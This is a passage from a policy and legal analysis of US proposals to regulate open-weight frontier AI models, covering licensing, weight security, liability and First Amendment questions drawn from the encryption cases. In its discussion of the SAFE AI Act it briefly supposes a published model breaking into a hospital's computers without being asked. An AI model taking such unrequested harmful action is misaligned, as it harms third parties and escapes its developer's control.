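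But the definition does not compare publication with other forms of release. In the earlier example, publishing the model brings 600 units of benefit and 500 of harm, a net gain of 100. If selling online access would bring 550 units of benefit and only 50 of harm, its net gain would be 500. Both options would pass, so an assessor who wanted the better result would need a standard that compared the two.

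The July text could be much clearer about marginal risk. Help with a weapon counts towards catastrophic risk only if it is "not publicly available". Help from a rival's downloadable model probably does not count as publicly available, though an open developer could argue that it does and that its own model therefore adds no risk of this kind. But a separate exclusion for public information applies only when the source is something other than a foundation model, and that limit would have little purpose if the developer's argument were right.

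Liability for derivatives is narrower than it would have been under SB 1047. The bill's transparency section sets civil penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a continuing violation of its rules on frameworks, reports and audits. A developer would still have to consider derivatives, because the bill's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify, and catastrophic risk includes deployment that materially contributes to a disaster.

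### The three proposals in December

In early December 2026, Congress had three competing proposals for frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

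Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. With a law, developers would at least know in advance that they need permission, which Anthropic did not know in June.

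The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. That leaves developers more freedom but could make a decision to block a model harder to predict. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, who helped lead the original bill but has not formally joined the new version.

The draft SAFE AI Act comes from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or offered them to others. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, limit how quickly companies increase their models' capabilities.

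| Proposal | Who tests the models | What could stop a release | Likely difficulty for an open developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | A government decision to block a dangerous model | No binding standard to show in advance what is acceptable |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Lack of the required approval | Officials may want safeguards that users of the weights cannot remove |
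| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Failure to meet federal standards, or a decision by the Commerce Secretary | Standards may assume that the developer still controls the model; liability for unintended actions |

Weight security gets less attention in the public debate over these proposals than the power to block releases. Hashim and colleagues do not mention it in their comparison. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the SAFE sponsors promise safety frameworks, incident reporting and greater transparency, but do not mention theft. Yet any law that blocks releases needs a strong security duty. If the government blocks a model because it could help someone build a weapon, thieves have much to gain from stealing it, and its developer can no longer end the security duty by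 publishing.

Such a law would also need to provide for models the developer can neither publish nor sell. A company forced to store such a model indefinitely would pay for security and earn nothing from the model. Secure deletion should therefore end the duty to secure the weights, as it does under the EU Code.

All of this could change quickly. The current Congress ends in early January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

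### Would the SAFE AI Act end open-weight release?

The SAFE draft could end open-weight release for the most capable models, but the objection that it would end all open-weight release is too broad. The provisions Hashim and colleagues describe do not ban publishing weights. They would apply to open and closed models alike, and a developer could release a model that met the federal standards unless the Commerce Secretary found it unacceptably dangerous. Because the draft is about frontier AI, it would probably have little effect on small open models.

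The effect on open developers would depend largely on standards that nobody has written yet. A standard that a model must not give expert help with biological weapons, even after fine-tuning, would be hard to meet, but an open developer could do so by removing dangerous material from the training data or by publishing a less capable model. A developer that publishes weights could not meet a standard that required it to monitor use or be able to withdraw the model. Congress could rule out this second kind of standard by stating in the act that standards may measure the danger of a release but may not require developers to control other people's copies. The final text of SB 1047 solved its shutdown problem in a similar way.

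The power to require "meaningful human oversight" raises the same issue. Hashim and colleagues discuss it mainly as a way to prevent fully automated AI research, which takes place inside the company. An oversight requirement limited to that research would not affect publication, but one that covered everything a model does after release would rule out open weights.

The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which could discourage publication even when the standards allow it. If a published model broke into a hospital's computers without anyone asking it to, the hospital could presumably sue the developer, even though the developer would have had no logs and no way to intervene. The outcome is less clear if a stranger had fine-tuned the model first. The developer would argue that the stranger's changes caused the break-in, and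 the hospital would argue that a developer who publishes weights expects people to change them.

The case is different when a criminal orders a model to attack a hospital, because the criminal intended the attack. The rule may not cover deliberate misuse. If it doesn't, open developers would avoid the liability they feared most under SB 1047. Lawmakers could settle this by specifying whose intention counts and how much modification transfers responsibility to someone else.

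The draft's timing is also a weakness. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If open models keep catching up at their recent pace, people could download models well beyond today's best closed ones before the standards apply. The delay would also give developers worried about the new rules a reason to publish early, and an emergency order would come too late for weights already online.

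### The July letter and its critics

Nvidia organised the July 2026 open letter against premature limits on open weights while the Trump administration was considering restrictions aimed at Chinese models. Masnick (2026), the editor of the technology blog Techdirt, notes that OpenAI and Google signed only days later, after their absence had become the main story; Anthropic never signed.

The late signatures are weak evidence of what those two companies believe, because signing the letter did not commit anyone to publish a model. Nvidia also has an obvious commercial interest in open models, since people who run them need chips. The letter's argument that defenders benefit from open models deserves an answer regardless of who makes it, but a long list of signatories does not show that the benefits exceed the risks for the most dangerous models.

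Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected a ban on open models but asked that open and closed models face the same tests. Masnick then objected in a headline that the company "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good".

The critics are right that it is hard to treat open and closed models equally. Filters and user bans work only on closed models, so a model can pass a test for sale but fail the same test for publication, which benefits companies that sell access. But that outcome is unfair only if publication adds no real danger. If a published model would really help someone spread a deadly virus, there is a reason for the law to treat it differently, even though Anthropic would profit. The loudest critics of the October draft thought it too lenient, which weakens the suspicion that Anthropic wanted the strictest possible rules for its rivals.

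The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes protecting open weights with a legal safe harbor, a rule that protects people who meet set conditions. Its starting point is that Chinese laboratories have become the world's default source of open models. A safe harbor could work alongside a power to block releases if its conditions included testing a model with its refusals removed. Developers whose models passed would know they could publish, and officials could concentrate on the few models that failed.

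### Are model weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. A requirement to get a licence before publishing weights would be a prior restraint if weights count as speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether they do.

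Weights differ from most things that courts have protected. Nobody chooses the numbers one by one, and a reader would learn nothing from the first ten weights of Llama 3. People want weights mainly to run them on a computer. But scientists also study published weights to find out how models work, and a developer that publishes them with a research paper is sharing its results with other researchers. A court might protect that exchange even if it found no expression in the individual numbers.

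A developer that wants to publish its weights probably has a stronger free speech claim than a company that sells online access, because the developer gives the public the weights themselves. A company like Anthropic, which sells access, would have to argue that the model's answers, or the service as a whole, are speech.

### What the encryption cases decided

American courts faced a similar question in the 1990s, when export rules required a licence to post strong encryption software online. Three people who wanted to share such software sued the government, but the courts did not clearly settle the question.

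Philip Karn, an engineer, asked to export a book on cryptography and a computer disk containing source code printed in that book. Officials allowed the book and refused the disk. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a federal judge upheld the refusal. He assumed that the code was speech but found that the government was concerned with what the software could do, not with any idea it expressed. An appeals court sent the case back after the government changed its rules.

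Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had more success challenging the licensing rules over an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three appeals judges held that his source code was speech, because programmers use code to explain ideas to each other. They struck down the rules as applied to it because officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a license, with no firm deadline and without adequate court review. The judges limited their decision to source code, which people can read, and did not decide whether the machine-readable version was speech. The full court then withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the decision is influential but not binding.

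*Junger v. Daley* (2000) did produce a lasting appeals court decision. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government may regulate it more freely than purely expressive speech because code also makes computers perform tasks. A restriction is allowed if it serves an important government interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and does not burden much more speech than necessary. The court did not decide whether the encryption rules met this test.

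A copyright case is more favorable to governments. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The court accepted that even machine-readable code can be speech, but it upheld the order because the law regulated what the program did.

Weights resemble machine-readable code more than source code, so *Corley* is probably the closest guide. If a court followed it, the government could restrict publication of a model that gave expert help with biological weapons, if it had good evidence of the danger. The government would have more trouble defending a rule that made developers wait for permission to publish any model above a computing threshold, since many of those models might be harmless.

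### Protections in a licensing scheme

Vagle argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights are speech. This is sensible, because if Congress omits them and a court later decides that weights are speech, the court could strike down the whole system just as officials are trying to stop a dangerous release.

The usual model is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film censorship system. The Court held that a censor must decide within a short, fixed time. If the censor wants to stop a film, the government must go to court and prove its case, and the court must rule quickly. The judges in *Bernstein* applied these requirements to encryption software.

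For model weights, the law would need to define the dangers that justify refusing permission to publish, and preferably the tests that show them. A standard such as "contrary to national security" would give officials too much discretion. The regulator should also have to give reasons, even if it keeps the technical details from the public, and a judge should be able to see the secret evidence.

The deadline is the hardest part to design. If a missed deadline counts as refusal, an agency can block a model by doing nothing, but if it counts as approval, an overworked agency might let out a model that nobody can take back. *Freedman* suggests requiring the agency, by the deadline, either to approve the release or to ask a court for a short order delaying it. The developer would not have to sue, and a dangerous model would not be released by default.

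The use of export controls in June 2026 falls well short of this. Commerce acted by directive, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under the Act from the usual court review of federal agencies, though a company can still bring a constitutional claim. A developer ordered not to publish would have a better argument against such a directive than against a licensing law with clear standards and quick access to a judge. Of the December proposals, the MONITOR Act most needs these protections because it would require permission for every release it covers.

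Congress could avoid a prior restraint by imposing liability after publication instead. Courts would find that easier to accept, but it would work poorly for weights, because a published file cannot be recalled by awarding damages, and a terrorist attack could cause more harm than any developer could pay for.

Even a lawful order against publication may not last. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case months later, after another publication printed similar information. An order against an American developer could lose its purpose in the same way if a Chinese company published an equally capable model first.
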